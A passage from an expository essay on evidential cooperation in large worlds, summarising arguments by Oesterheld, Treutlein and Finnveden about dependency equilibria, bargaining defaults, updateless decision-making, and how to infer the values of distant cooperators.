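The first number in each sum is what she produces for herself. The other two are what she expects from the other player if he is of her type or of the other type. Even if their choices are perfectly correlated, she should defect. With ten other players, she expects 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 from cooperating and 3 + 15 + 0 = 18 from defecting, so universal cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium. (With ten players in all, the figures would be 20 and 16.5.) As in Finnveden's paperclip and staple example, her sacrifice matters less as the number of players grows.

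Treutlein also proves, building on a result of Spohn's, that any plan is a dependency equilibrium if every type likes it at least as much as the self-interested outcome. The idea is as follows:

1. Suppose the agents are almost certain that everyone will follow the plan, but leave a tiny probability that everyone will act selfishly instead.
2. An agent who follows the plan should expect the others to follow it too.
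3. An agent who departs from the plan must be in the unlikely case, so she should expect all the others to act selfishly.
4. Departing therefore gives her no more than the self-interested outcome, which is no better for her than the plan. This remains true however small the probability in step 1 is.

So agents who reason evidentially can cooperate without making a mistake by their own standards. But the result doesn't imply that they will, because universal defection is also a dependency equilibrium, and so is every other plan that meets the condition, however unequally it divides the gains. The proof also assumes an extremely strong link between the agents' choices, in which one agent's departure from the plan shows that everyone else has departed too. If the agents believe that their choices are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria. The concept of dependency equilibrium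 doesn't help determine which beliefs are reasonable.

### What happens without a deal?

The Nash bargaining solution measures each agent's gain relative to a default, or disagreement point, the outcome if there is no compromise. When people bargain, the default is what happens if talks fail. In ECL there are no talks, so the default is harder to identify.

Oesterheld suggests several ways to measure the gains from compromise. One is to compare a full compromise with no compromise. Another is to compare what an agent should expect if she cooperates and if she defects. A third is to compare the compromise with and without her participation. The second is closest to the decision she faces, but he considers it hard to calculate.

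Treutlein finds it natural to start with everyone pursuing their own values, since agents would do this if their decisions were not linked. In the main alternative, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1953, players choose their default acts as threats to secure a better deal.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice and Bob get 3 each if both act selfishly and 4 each if both cooperate. Bob can also choose an act that leaves Alice with −3 and himself with 2. If selfish behaviour is the default, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 4 each. If Bob's threat is the default, it gives Alice 2.5 and Bob 4.75, so Alice does worse than if neither had tried to cooperate.

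This outcome is also a dependency equilibrium. If Alice believes that Bob will carry out his threat unless she accepts the deal, accepting is her best choice. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such threats, but his equilibrium concept doesn't rule out giving in. The claim that they should refuse therefore needs a separate argument about which beliefs agents should have.

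### Could a subgroup do better alone?

A compromise can benefit everyone and still fail if some cooperators would do better by cooperating only with each other. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving.

The Nash bargaining solution doesn't always pass this test. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each produce 3 units for their own values. Alice and Bob can each instead produce 2.5 units each for Alice and Bob, or 2 units each for all three. Carol's only other option is to produce half a unit each for Alice and Bob. The Nash solution gives Carol 5.67 units and Alice and Bob 4.33 each, even though Carol produces nothing for them and they could get 5 each by cooperating without her.

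In a second example, cooperation between two agents harms a third. Carol happens to benefit when Alice and Bob pursue their separate goals, but not when they pursue a goal that they share:

| | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pursue their own goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Alice and Bob pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Alice and Bob choose an option that helps all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |

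Suppose that whenever one or more people leave a deal, everyone else pursues their own goals. Carol will then reject any deal that gives her less than 15, and Alice and Bob will leave any deal that gives each of them less than 8. Neither Alice nor Bob will accept less than the 5 they could get alone. No possible outcome meets all these conditions, so no compromise is stable.

But Carol has no good reason to expect Alice and Bob to act selfishly if she leaves, since they do better by working together. If she expects them to work together, she can count on only 5, and the outcome in which Alice and Bob get 8 each is stable.

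Treutlein proves that, under additive separability, some division is always stable if agents are pessimistic in this way. A group considering leaving assumes that the outsiders will respond in the way that is worst for it, but the outsiders can use only strategies that are efficient for themselves or for some group they might join. They therefore can't hurt others merely as a threat. The proof applies to agents who know one another's values and options. In ECL, outsiders would never learn that a group had left, so their "response" is what the group's members should expect the outsiders to do, given the decision to leave.

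Stability of this kind can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Carol, for example, gets 5 instead of 15. Treutlein takes such cases as a strong reason not to use the self-interested outcome as the default. He suggests instead using what each agent could get alone under the pessimistic assumption, and expects this to make the bargaining solution stable.

It doesn't do so in the first example, because each agent could still get 3 alone. The default is therefore unchanged, the Nash solution still gives Alice and Bob 4.33 each, and they would still leave. A default that was itself a stable division would work, because any group that could improve on the compromise could also have improved on the default. But there may be many stable divisions, and agents who can't communicate would all have to start from the same one.

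## Should one decide before or after learning one's own position?

An agent who knows little about her own position may welcome a compromise, then lose interest when she learns that she is unusually powerful or that her values are unusually common. She may also learn so much about what others will do that her own choice stops being evidence about theirs. If everyone waits for such information before deciding, they can all end up worse off.

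### When information destroys cooperation

Oesterheld adds a devious postal worker to the donation game, in which cooperating gives each of the 19 other players $2 and defecting gives the player herself $5. A player writes "C" on her postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker reads it and tells her that he and his colleagues have watched these games for years and can predict the replies almost perfectly. They now tell all players what the others will choose and let them change their cards. In her game, he says, 18 of the others will defect and one will cooperate.

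She should expect about one other cooperator whatever she does, and $2 from that person, so she gets $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. Even an evidential decision theorist therefore defects. Learning that all 19 others were going to cooperate would not have changed this, since defecting would still pay her $5 more.

The other players hear similar predictions and reason in the same way, so nearly all of them defect. Oesterheld writes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A player who was the only one to hear a prediction could profit from it, but when everyone hears one, 19 players get $7 and one gets nothing, although they could have had $38 each.

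In the donation ladder, where each player can give $5 to the next in line or keep $2, players only have to learn their own places. The first player has nobody before her, so she gains nothing by giving and keeps her $2. The second can receive money only from the first. She can work out that the first will keep it, so she keeps hers too, and so does everyone else down the line. If none of the 100 players knew her place and they all gave, each could expect 0.99 × $5 = $4.95. (A player far down the line may doubt that everyone before her reasoned this way. Her own choice would then still be some evidence about the player before her.)

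### Choosing a policy in advance

In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, so Omega asks her for the $100.

Paying now only costs her $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so she should have committed to paying if she could. Oesterheld argues that this holds as long as she doesn't know the result, even if the coin has already landed.

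Someone who takes the updated standpoint refuses to pay, because she chooses the act that is best given everything she now knows, while someone who takes the updateless standpoint pays, because she follows the policy that was best before she learned her situation. The two standpoints differ only in unusual cases. Someone who takes the updateless standpoint still uses what she learns, so if she bites into a foul apple, she throws it away, as she would have planned to do.

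The postal worker and the ladder are two such cases. An updateless player cooperates whatever the postal worker tells her. If the others are like her, he will correctly predict cooperation. In the ladder, an updateless first player gives away her $5 even though nobody can give to her, because before she knew her position, a policy of giving was worth $4.95 and a policy of keeping the money was worth $2.

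### The cake maker

Information about an agent's own position can also change which compromise she prefers. Suppose two agents each have a cake maker. Both machines will make the same flavour, which is equally likely to be vanilla or strawberry. Each agent can have her machine send one unit of cake to herself or 1.2 units to the other agent. The first agent gets 2 units of utility from each unit of vanilla and 1 from each unit of strawberry, and the second has the opposite tastes.

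| | Each agent's expected utility before the flavour is known | Vanilla lover, if it is vanilla | Strawberry lover, if it is vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their cake | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Both give it away | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| All of it goes to whoever likes it more | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents prefer the last plan. If the flavour turns out to be vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing under this plan, whereas she would have had 1 by keeping her own cake. Judging by what she now knows, she should refuse.

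They can still cooperate after learning the flavour. Under the Nash bargaining solution, both then give their cake away. Each of them gets 1.8 on average, which is 0.4 less than if they had decided before learning the flavour.

The two standpoints also imply different weights for the compromise. Before the flavour is known, the agents do best by adding up their utilities with equal weights. Once they learn that the flavour is vanilla, they will both give their cake away only if the strawberry lover's utility counts for about 1.7 to 2.4 times as much as the vanilla lover's. Updateless agents would keep the equal weights whatever the flavour. Oesterheld therefore considers updatelessness relevant to how ECL should weight different value systems.

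### Should a powerful civilisation keep to the compromise?

Suppose either Alice or Bob will become powerful, with equal probability. The powerful one can produce either 10 units for their own values or 8 units for Alice's values and 8 for Bob's. Before they know who it will be, each expects 5 units if both plan to be selfish and 8 if both plan to share. If Alice then learns that she is the powerful one, she gets 2 units less by sharing than by being selfish, and Bob can give her nothing in return.

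In a large world, Alice's discovery that she is powerful does less to undermine the compromise. She may be powerful here, but elsewhere there are powerful agents with Bob's values and weak ones with hers. Her decision to share is evidence that powerful agents with Bob's values will share too. So if she cares about what happens everywhere, she has an evidential reason to keep to the compromise even after learning her position.

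The same is true of counterfactual mugging. If many copies of an altruist play the game in distant regions, about half of them get heads. When her own coin lands tails, her paying $100 is evidence that all her copies would pay, and so that those who got heads receive $10,000. Each pair of one copy who got heads and one who got tails gains $9,900 in total. To have reason to pay, she needs to follow EDT and care about distant regions, but she doesn't need to be updateless.

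This works because the coin lands differently in different regions. But some facts are the same everywhere, such as how common a value system is across the whole universe. If Alice learned that everyone with Bob's values was weak, she would know that there were no powerful agents with his values to cooperate with. She would then have a reason to promote those values only from the updateless standpoint.

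An early civilisation is in a similar position, since it may be able to help later civilisations that cannot help it in return. But if its values concern the whole universe, later agents can still promote them, so coming first gives it little reason to leave the compromise.

Treutlein's example with square-root returns shows what happens when a civilisation learns that its values are rare. Three quarters of agents hold one value system and a quarter hold another. Suppose each value system was equally likely to be the common one. The figures below are what an agent expects from each other agent. The middle row uses the Nash solution with each type's gain weighted by how common the type is.

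| | Common values | Rare values | Average before anyone knows which are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Nash solution, chosen afterwards | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Even split of resources, chosen beforehand | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A civilisation with rare values does better under either the even split or the Nash solution than with no deal, so it has reason to stay in the deal. Agents with common values do worse under the even split than with no deal, so they will stick to it only if they are updateless. If they aren't, everyone can still benefit from the Nash solution, although it is worth less on average than the even split.

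Agents may even update on the fact that they exist. Finnveden notes that this can rationally lead each agent to believe that agents like her are more common than others think. In Treutlein's square-root model with two equally common types, the gains from trade fall from 41% to 5.4% if agents of each type come to believe that their own type makes up three quarters of the other agents. Agents who kept their original beliefs would still expect 41%.

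Treutlein's model uses the updated standpoint. An agent learns her type and then makes a single binding decision, so the gains depend on what she believes at that moment. In the model, she can't break or renegotiate the compromise after learning more, or spend resources on research before deciding. A real civilisation would make many decisions over a long period and learn things in between. Unless it could bind itself, it would keep to the compromise only if the compromise still looked worthwhile after each discovery, which Treutlein's results about gains and equilibria don't guarantee.

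So the updateless standpoint can increase the gains from cooperation and keep bad news from undermining it, but it requires an extra premise that many evidential decision theorists reject. According to Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ on LessWrong, updatelessness might take someone all or part of the way to this kind of cooperation.

### Objections to the updateless standpoint

The simplest objection is that paying after a loss is irrational. The player knows that the coin landed tails, so paying $100 gains her nothing. People who pay do better on average, but that gives her no reason to pay, because the average includes an outcome that she knows did not happen.

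Oesterheld replies that someone who had always reasoned correctly about commitments would already have decided to be updateless in general, and so would pay even if she had never heard of this game. But this doesn't give someone who made no such decision a reason to pay. Oesterheld mentions arguments that don't depend on an earlier commitment, but considers them more complicated and less well established. He also notes that uncertainty about who or where one is can sometimes lead ordinary decision theorists to act the same way. For example, if Omega predicts by simulating the player, she may be the simulation, in which case her paying would earn the real player $10,000. This reasoning doesn't help in ECL, because ECL doesn't involve anyone simulating us.

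Another difficulty is deciding how much knowledge an agent should set aside. She could disregard the result of the coin toss, her civilisation's power, how common her values are, or even the fact that she exists. If she also disregarded what her values are, she would have nothing of her own to bargain for. Distant agents who disregarded different facts would favour different compromises.

One answer is to decide using the beliefs one holds at the moment of commitment. Someone who commits today then binds herself only with respect to what she learns later. We know almost nothing about distant agents, so a commitment made now would cover most of what there is to learn. It would not cover what we already know, and agents who had learned much more before they committed might prefer a different compromise.

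Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* supports a version of this answer for evidential decision theorists. Alice and Bb each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. They can choose a program that always defects or an updateless program that cooperates if its own choice is sufficiently correlated with that of the other player's program. Alice thinks Bob has a 50% chance of choosing the updateless program, but that her choice of program is no evidence about his.

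Alice expects 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 if she chooses the updateless program, which cooperates, and $5 if she chooses the program that defects. The two updateless programs are correlated, but Alice and Bob are not, so she has no reason to choose the program that cooperates.

Finnveden concludes that an evidential decision theorist would want her successors to help the agents she was correlated with when she chose those successors, regardless of whom the successors are correlated with. This conflicts with Oesterheld's claim that people who reject CDT would commit to being fully updateless. Finnveden assumes that neither side can predict or observe the other's choice. If Alice and Bob could see each other's programs, the updateless program would be a much better choice.

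Agents who commit at the same stage can still start from different priors. Finnveden gives the example of Alice and Bob, who could make a deal that depends on whether some claim is true. Alice thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true, and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance. Alice would rather Bob paid her if the claim is false, and Bob doesn't mind whether he pays if it is true or if it is false, so their deal becomes a bet. Such bets look good to both sides in advance, but agents with badly mistaken beliefs will lose heavily by making them.

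The earlier worry that people are bad at making binding commitments applies here too. But people do keep promises after their original reasons for making them are gone, and someone's imperfect commitment is some evidence that others will keep theirs. The evidence is weak if she expects to break her commitment when keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

*Implications of ECL*, a draft by Finnveden, warns that people might rush into unwise commitments to get a better bargaining position, which could make everyone worse off. Waiting reduces this risk, but it gives people more time to learn too much before they commit. The draft warns against that too, because evidential decision theorists can influence only what they haven't yet learned about.

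### Could research into distant values do harm?

Whether an agent should seek information depends on what the information is about. Finnveden shows this with three people who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice influences Bob's, in the sense of being evidence about it. Bob thinks his choice influences Carol's in the same way, and Carol thinks hers influences Alice's. Each influence has a strength of 0.5 and runs in only one direction. This could happen if each person had already seen evidence about what one of the others chose.

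If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that he sends money to Carol, which is worthless to Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol instead, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, which gives her a net gain of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Alice should therefore help Carol, who can influence her, rather than Bob, whom she can influence.

Now suppose each link is equally likely to be perfect or absent, and for $0.10 anyone can find out whether a particular link exists. Alice has three main policies:

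| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send money to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if she finds that she influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if she finds that Carol influences her | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

The second policy does badly because Bob, if he follows it too, will help Alice only if he influences Carol, and his influence on Carol is no use to Alice. Under the third, Bob helps Alice whenever she influences him, and her choice affects what she expects from him only in those cases. So Alice should investigate who can influence her, and she has no separate reason to investigate whom she can influence. Finnveden finds this puzzling.

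In symmetrical cases, the result is closer to common sense, because research can make cooperation possible. Suppose two people can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and the correlation between them is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. If they always pay, each expects to lose $0.10. If they first find out the correlation and pay only when it is 0.5, each expects to gain $0.25, minus the cost of finding out.

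Research of this kind doesn't weaken links on average. Carol's influence on Alice is the probability that Alice gives if Carol does, minus the probability that Alice gives if Carol doesn't. Each of these probabilities is an average over what the research might find. If Carol's choice has no bearing on the findings, the possible findings have the same weights in both averages, and subtracting one from the other gives:

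influence now = P(*e*) × influence if *e* + P(not *e*) × influence if not *e*

where *e* is a possible finding. Some links may turn out stronger and others weaker, but the expected strength stays the same. Alice must not treat her own decision as one of the findings, though. Once she takes it as given, Carol's choice can tell Carol nothing about it, and Carol's influence falls to zero. In *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence*, Finnveden extends the earlier condition for a mutually beneficial deal to agents who can investigate their correlations.

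Finnveden thinks research is safe for agents who keep updating if it doesn't change whom they are correlated with and doesn't tell them too much about their own bargaining position. Research into distant agents' values could show what art lovers elsewhere enjoy, which would make it easier to help them. But it could also show that hardly anyone loves art, and agents with more common values might then demand a larger share of the gains.

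Finnveden compares this to a market in which people don't know exactly what the goods are worth to them. If they find out, the goods can go to those who value them most, but some people also learn that what they brought is worth less than they thought. Risk-averse people would rather avoid that second effect. It might therefore be best for everyone to commit to their present estimates of one another's bargaining power before investigating what each of them wants, though Finnveden hasn't shown this. For now, human research is unlikely to reveal much about our bargaining position, because nobody can observe distant agents.

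## What do distant cooperators value, and can we know?

Premise 4 is that distant agents care about our region and that we care about theirs. Even if they do care, we can help them only if we know roughly what they want, and we can never ask them. We have to infer it from life on Earth or from general ideas about how minds and cultures develop.

### Who can take part?

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent's values must meet before she can gain from ECL:

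1. She cares about the state of the world, and not only about her own acts or experiences.
2. She cares about regions where other cooperators may live.
3. Other cooperators can work out what she wants in enough detail.
4. Some of them have the power to provide it.
5. She does better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does, which rules out zero-sum cases like that of the paperclip queen and the staple king.

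Many people who judge acts by rules or character instead of results can still meet the first condition, because few people ignore results entirely. In the survey of philosophers that Oesterheld uses, 44.1% judge acts by rules or character and 23.6% are consequentialists. Yet 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and only 7.6% would not. Many people who refuse to kill or lie also want others to kill and lie less. Distant agents could help to fulfil that wish because it is about the state of the world.

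The second condition may exclude more people. Most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, but they give little to charity and prefer local causes. Distant agents like them may care only faintly about our region. If an agent gives events here a thousandth of the weight she gives events at home, we would have to do a thousand times as much good for her to value it equally. An agent who has merely never heard of other regions can't help us, but ECL doesn't require reciprocity, so we still have a reason to help her.

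Oesterheld shows how the fourth condition can fail by inventing the Namuhs, a species in a distant region with slightly different laws of physics. They have art, science, humour and advanced decision theory, and they think about problems like the donation game much more than humans do. But they care only about real Namuhs, which couldn't exist in our region. They are indifferent to simulated Namuhs and to the happiness and suffering of every other species, so we can do nothing for them, however strongly their decisions correlate with ours. Few real views are this narrow. For example, someone who cares only about conscious species, and thinks there are very few of them, would still care about us if we met her criteria.

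His other example is a civilisation of mathematicians who want interesting mathematics to be known somewhere. They value a proof of a major conjecture very highly, the three-billionth digit of π hardly at all, and a second copy of a known proof not at all. They are the best mathematicians anywhere. We know exactly what they want, but we don't know what they have already proved, and they would probably discover anything we could.

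### Guessing values without contact

There are two main ways to estimate what distant cooperators want. One is to study people on Earth, especially those who accept the reasoning behind evidential cooperation. The other is to study the processes that give agents their values and predict what those processes produce elsewhere. Oesterheld suggests combining them by starting with human values and asking whether evolution would tend to favour the same values in other intelligent species.

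The desire for revenge is useful only to animals that live in groups and can remember who wronged them. A species that builds a civilisation probably meets both conditions, so this desire may be common in the universe. But it's easy to invent explanations like this for almost any human trait, and nobody can check them against life on another planet.

Biology can at best help us infer the values of a civilisation as a whole, and its cooperators may have unusual values because culture influences who takes an interest in ideas like ECL. Oesterheld suggests that people whose values are rare in their own society have more to gain from cooperation, and that open-minded people who enjoy abstract questions are more likely to come across the idea. He also suggests that anyone who thinks of goals as utility functions will find it easier to see how agents could have preferences about one another's universes,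 so AI researchers and game theorists may be especially common among cooperators.

There is little data on humans. In the philosophers' survey, the strongest correlations Oesterheld found with either answer to Newcomb's problem were about 0.15, and few of them concerned moral values. On the forum LessWrong, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one in 2012 and 2013. Surveys of LessWrong and related communities also found that members were overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. But these people have read many of the same writers, so their shared values may be an accident of how the communities began. Early supporters of an idea can also differ from the people who adopt it later. Computer users in 1970 had little in common with the general public, though nearly everyone uses a computer today.

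### What people want for distant societies

Oesterheld argues that the only values that matter for ECL are people's "far values", meaning what they want for places and people remote from them. For example, someone may support legal cannabis but be uncomfortable if her daughter smokes it. Distant agents can ignore her feelings about her daughter, but they may be able to act on her views about society.

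There is almost no research on what people want for alien civilisations, so he turns to studies of what they want for the future. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies with 595 participants in total. The participants imagined society in 2050 after some change, such as progress against climate change, looser abortion laws, legal marijuana or more power for a religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in its problems and development, and in people's character and values. The researchers compared these ratings with participants' present attitudes, such as their willingness to vote for a Muslim politician.

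People expected a more atheist society to be less friendly but more competent, and a society with legal marijuana to be less friendly and less competent. Only the expectation that a change would make people warmer and more moral was consistently linked to support for it. Expectations about crime, wealth or technology mattered much less. This surprised Oesterheld, who knew of no moral philosophers who discussed judging outcomes by people's virtue. If distant agents have the same concern, cooperators should care about people's character as well as their welfare.

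However, participants were not asked whether people in 2050 would be better off overall, so they may have valued kindness as a sign of welfare. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would also disagree about what makes a society moral. And the results are correlations, so people may have expected a policy to make their neighbours nicer because they already favoured it. Oesterheld treats the findings as an illustration and says they should not yet guide action. He cites similar results from other policy areas, but the original studies don't appear on FORRT's page of attempts to replicate work from *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, the journal that published them.

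Oesterheld uses construal level theory to infer what alien civilisations might value from what people want for the year 2050. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or that are distant in time, in space or socially. For example, a guest thinks of a wedding next year as a celebration of the couple's love, but the day before it she thinks about what to wear. If all kinds of distance have the same effect, what people want for the distant future is some guide to what they want for distant planets. Oesterheld also expects the theory to apply to other intelligent species, because building a civilisation requires abstract thought.

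The theory has done badly in recent tests. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, report on experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Two of the experiments repeated well-known studies, and two extended the same method to other kinds of distance. The table shows how much more abstractly people thought about distant things than near ones, in standard deviations:

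| Kind of distance | Original study | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | – | 0.03 |

The negative result for social distance disappeared once the researchers accounted for some of the abstract answers also sounding more positive. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that nineteen of twenty randomly selected studies failed to replicate with larger samples.

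Defenders of the theory respond in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the multi-country project included inattentive participants and people who weren't answering in their native language, and that it suggested distance in weak or confusing ways. Their reanalysis of some of its data and a new study both showed an effect of distance in time. These criticisms of one project may be fair, but they don't explain the nineteen failures in the audit. An effect of time alone would also help little here, because the theory has to connect how people think about the future with how they think about other planets.

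Bain and colleagues asked people about 2050 directly, so their results don't depend on the theory, but the step from 2050 to aliens has lost most of its support. Oesterheld also mentions evidence that thinking abstractly makes people care less about loyalty, authority and purity, which would make far values more liberal. But *Does an Abstract Mind-Set Increase the Internal Consistency of Moral Attitudes* (2020) reports two preregistered studies, with 694 American and Turkish participants, that did not reproduce this effect.

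### Evolved beings or AIs?

Nearly all agents in the universe either evolved or descend from agents who did, but they may not have kept the values evolution gave them. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to build superintelligent AI, and says its goals may differ from its makers' because it may be difficult to program an AI to share them. People in these civilisations might also copy their brains into software. These copies could multiply and run faster than biological minds, and he thinks they would be more willing to adopt non-causal decision theories. Civilisations that destroy themselves early, or never leave their planet, should count for less.

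A compromise that gives more weight to agents with more resources may therefore lean towards what AIs want. How far it leans depends on how varied their goals are. Suppose AIs with unintended goals hold 90% of the cooperators' resources, but no single goal accounts for more than 0.1% of the total. Half of the other 10% belongs to agents who want others to be happy. If weight is proportional to resources, happiness gets 5% of the weight, at least fifty times as much as any one AI goal. A civilisation that can serve only a few goals should probably still choose happiness. But if civilisations everywhere make the same few mistakes in building AI, a handful of strange goals could outweigh everything that evolved beings care about.

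Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. AIs also matter to our decision only as far as their decisions correlate with ours, and an AI may reason less like us than an evolved alien would.

### Is a near miss worth anything?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one small part of them could ruin a future designed around the rest. In his example, a mind with almost all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, a future we design from a rough description of them may be worthless to the aliens.

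Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than Yudkowsky does. He argues that a world of endlessly repeated happiness would be boring but still much better than a world full of suffering, though he admits that the priority he gives to preventing suffering may affect this judgement. He also points out that Yudkowsky was writing about AI, where the main problem is getting a machine to care about human values at all. He is right that cooperators already have a reason to care about one another's values and lack only knowledge of them, but the objection is that they can't get enough of that knowledge.

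His best reply is that the makers of an AI usually want it to have one particular group's values, whereas a cooperator only has to benefit many other cooperators, whoever they are. How easy this is depends on how values are distributed. If they form small, separate clusters, a cooperator that guesses slightly wrong produces something nobody wants, but if they spread continuously over a compact region, it still benefits some agents, though not the ones it intended.

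Oesterheld leans towards the second picture. On Earth, many people hold the moral views of the Quran or those of the Bible, but few hold a mixture. He thinks this is partly an accident of history. The Bible could have included a command to fast during Ramadan, and in a large enough world, some versions of it include one.

A continuous spread of values, however, raises the expected benefit of a guess only if near misses are worth something. Suppose there are a million cooperators and 1,000 possible value systems, each so fragile that a near miss is worthless. If the cooperators all belong to ten of these systems, with 100,000 in each, a random guess has a 1% chance of benefiting 100,000 of them. If they are spread evenly over all 1,000, any guess benefits exactly 1,000. The average is 1,000 in both cases, though the even spread removes the risk of helping nobody.

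So fragility reduces the value of help but doesn't necessarily make it worthless. In the example from the first section, a suffering reducer could give others 100 units by giving up 1. If she has a one in twenty chance of guessing correctly what they want, and a wrong guess is worthless, her help is worth 5 units on average. That is still more than the 1 she gives up, but too little for an even deal if her correlation with agents with other values is only a tenth of her correlation with those who share hers. In that case, she would do better with help that doesn't depend on details, such as removing something that almost everyone dislikes.

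Oesterheld also suggests that far values are less fragile than near ones, because people who think abstractly focus on the central features of a situation. This inference also relies on construal level theory, so it is now much weaker.

### Which preferences count?

Suppose a thirsty woman asks to drink from Steve's glass, not knowing that the water is poisoned. Most people would say that Steve should refuse, because she wouldn't want the water if she knew about the poison. Idealising someone's preferences means working out what they would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Many people who approve of eating meat might change their minds if they knew more about factory farms, for example, so it's unclear whether reducing meat consumption would benefit them.

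Idealising values is harder when people change their minds because of moral arguments rather than facts. Hearing the arguments in a different order can lead even philosophers to different conclusions. Some arguments are also little better than tricks, and Oesterheld's extreme example is a scripture that brainwashes its readers. He proposes that we idealise each agent's values in the way she would want, since we can then expect others to treat our values as we would want. He concedes that this solves the problem only in theory. In practice, we would have to guess what aliens think about idealisation as well as what they value.

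When we idealise other people's values, we also risk replacing them with our own. Oesterheld, who is concerned about the suffering of wild animals, could conclude that environmentalists would support destroying habitats if they understood evolution better. But environmentalists could equally conclude that he would want to preserve nature if he spent more time admiring it, and he would not want them to act on that.

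Moral preferences have no special status in ECL. Oesterheld argues that cooperators should count every far preference that guides an agent's decisions. He wants distant beings to be happy and their civilisations to be fascinating, but considers only the first preference moral. If we counted only other agents' moral preferences, we should expect them to ignore our non-moral ones. Self-interested preferences count on the same terms, but they can rarely be satisfied by distant agents, who can't, for example, make someone's life here more comfortable.

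### What can we be confident about?

We can be fairly sure that aliens care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. Many of them probably want to satisfy the preferences of at least some others, such as those who can return a favour, because such cooperation is useful to social species in general. Most cooperators probably also care about more than welfare, so strict utilitarians are probably unusual. We can only guess what proportion of the cooperators are AIs, how widely their goals vary and how much benevolence matters to aliens.

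Oesterheld disagrees with people who conclude that we should serve only our own values because we can't be certain enough about anyone else's. He argues that we don't know how common our own values are either. Someone from a planet where everyone shared the same values might be justified in giving little weight to any other particular value system. But people on Earth have different values, so any one person's values are probably about as common here as some others, and she has no reason to assume that hers are more common elsewhere.

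This is a good reason not to give our own values extra weight in the compromise, even if we devote more resources to them because we know better how to serve them. In his introduction for CLR, Gloor recommends that we start with the value systems we can study on Earth when estimating other agents' values, assuming that substantial parts of the universe resemble our own. But Earth is only one planet, and nearly everything we know about moral values comes from a single species.

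## What would it change for people trying to do good?

Oesterheld concedes that ECL gives no guidance on how to vote on abortion, mass surveillance or the death penalty, because we know too little about what distant cooperators want. He still thinks it has practical consequences. Some actions would help distant cooperators whatever their values are, such as making sure that someone eventually learns what those values are. Other actions rely on the little we can already guess about those values. He presents many of his proposals as ideas to investigate further rather than as confident advice.

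### Campaigns over contested values

Suppose a woman cares more about suffering than most people in her society. She could campaign for others to care more about suffering and less about nature or happiness. But her campaigning is evidence that people elsewhere who care less about suffering than their neighbours do are campaigning for the opposite. Oesterheld compares this to a tug-of-war and advises both sides to stop.

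How strong this advice is depends on whom she correlates with. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden imagines two factions, A and B, whose supporters can either fight each other for influence or pay for something that both factions value. Suppose the factions are equally large, and that a supporter who campaigns wins 1 unit for her own faction and costs the other 1. The same effort spent on the shared good gives each faction *g*. Let *r* be how much evidence an A supporter's choice gives her about B supporters, relative to the evidence it gives her about other A supporters. For every unit that A supporters win by campaigning, she should expect B supporters to win back *r*. Campaigning is therefore worth 1 − *r* and the shared good (1 + *r*) × *g*, so she should choose the shared good if

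*g* > (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

Without ECL, *g* would have to be more than 1. If *r* is 1, campaigning achieves nothing and any shared good is better. If *r* is 1/3, *g* has to be more than 0.5, and if *r* is 1/10, *g* has to be more than 0.82. So if DiGiovanni is right that links between agents with different values are weak, campaigning keeps most of its value.

Oesterheld allows an exception for societies whose values are far from the average among cooperators, since everyone may gain if each such society moves towards the average. But campaigners can easily convince themselves that their own society is one of these. *Implications of ECL* accepts the argument against tugs-of-war but finds few uses for it, because today's most important contests, such as that between the United States and China, are not mainly about what the whole universe should be like.

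### Shared values, pluralism and reflection

People trying to do good would focus more on widely shared values and less on contested ones. Oesterheld imagines people who all care about justice, welfare and freedom, but who also have private concerns, such as their own comfort or their tribe. A compromise gives the private concerns the same total weight as before, but a single project can rarely serve many of them at once, whereas a project that improves welfare serves everyone.

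Forethought describes a similar case, in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with something that everyone values. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of her own simulations. Each owner then gets 1,000 times as much value if they all produce the shared good as she would if they all filled their galaxies with simulations of themselves.

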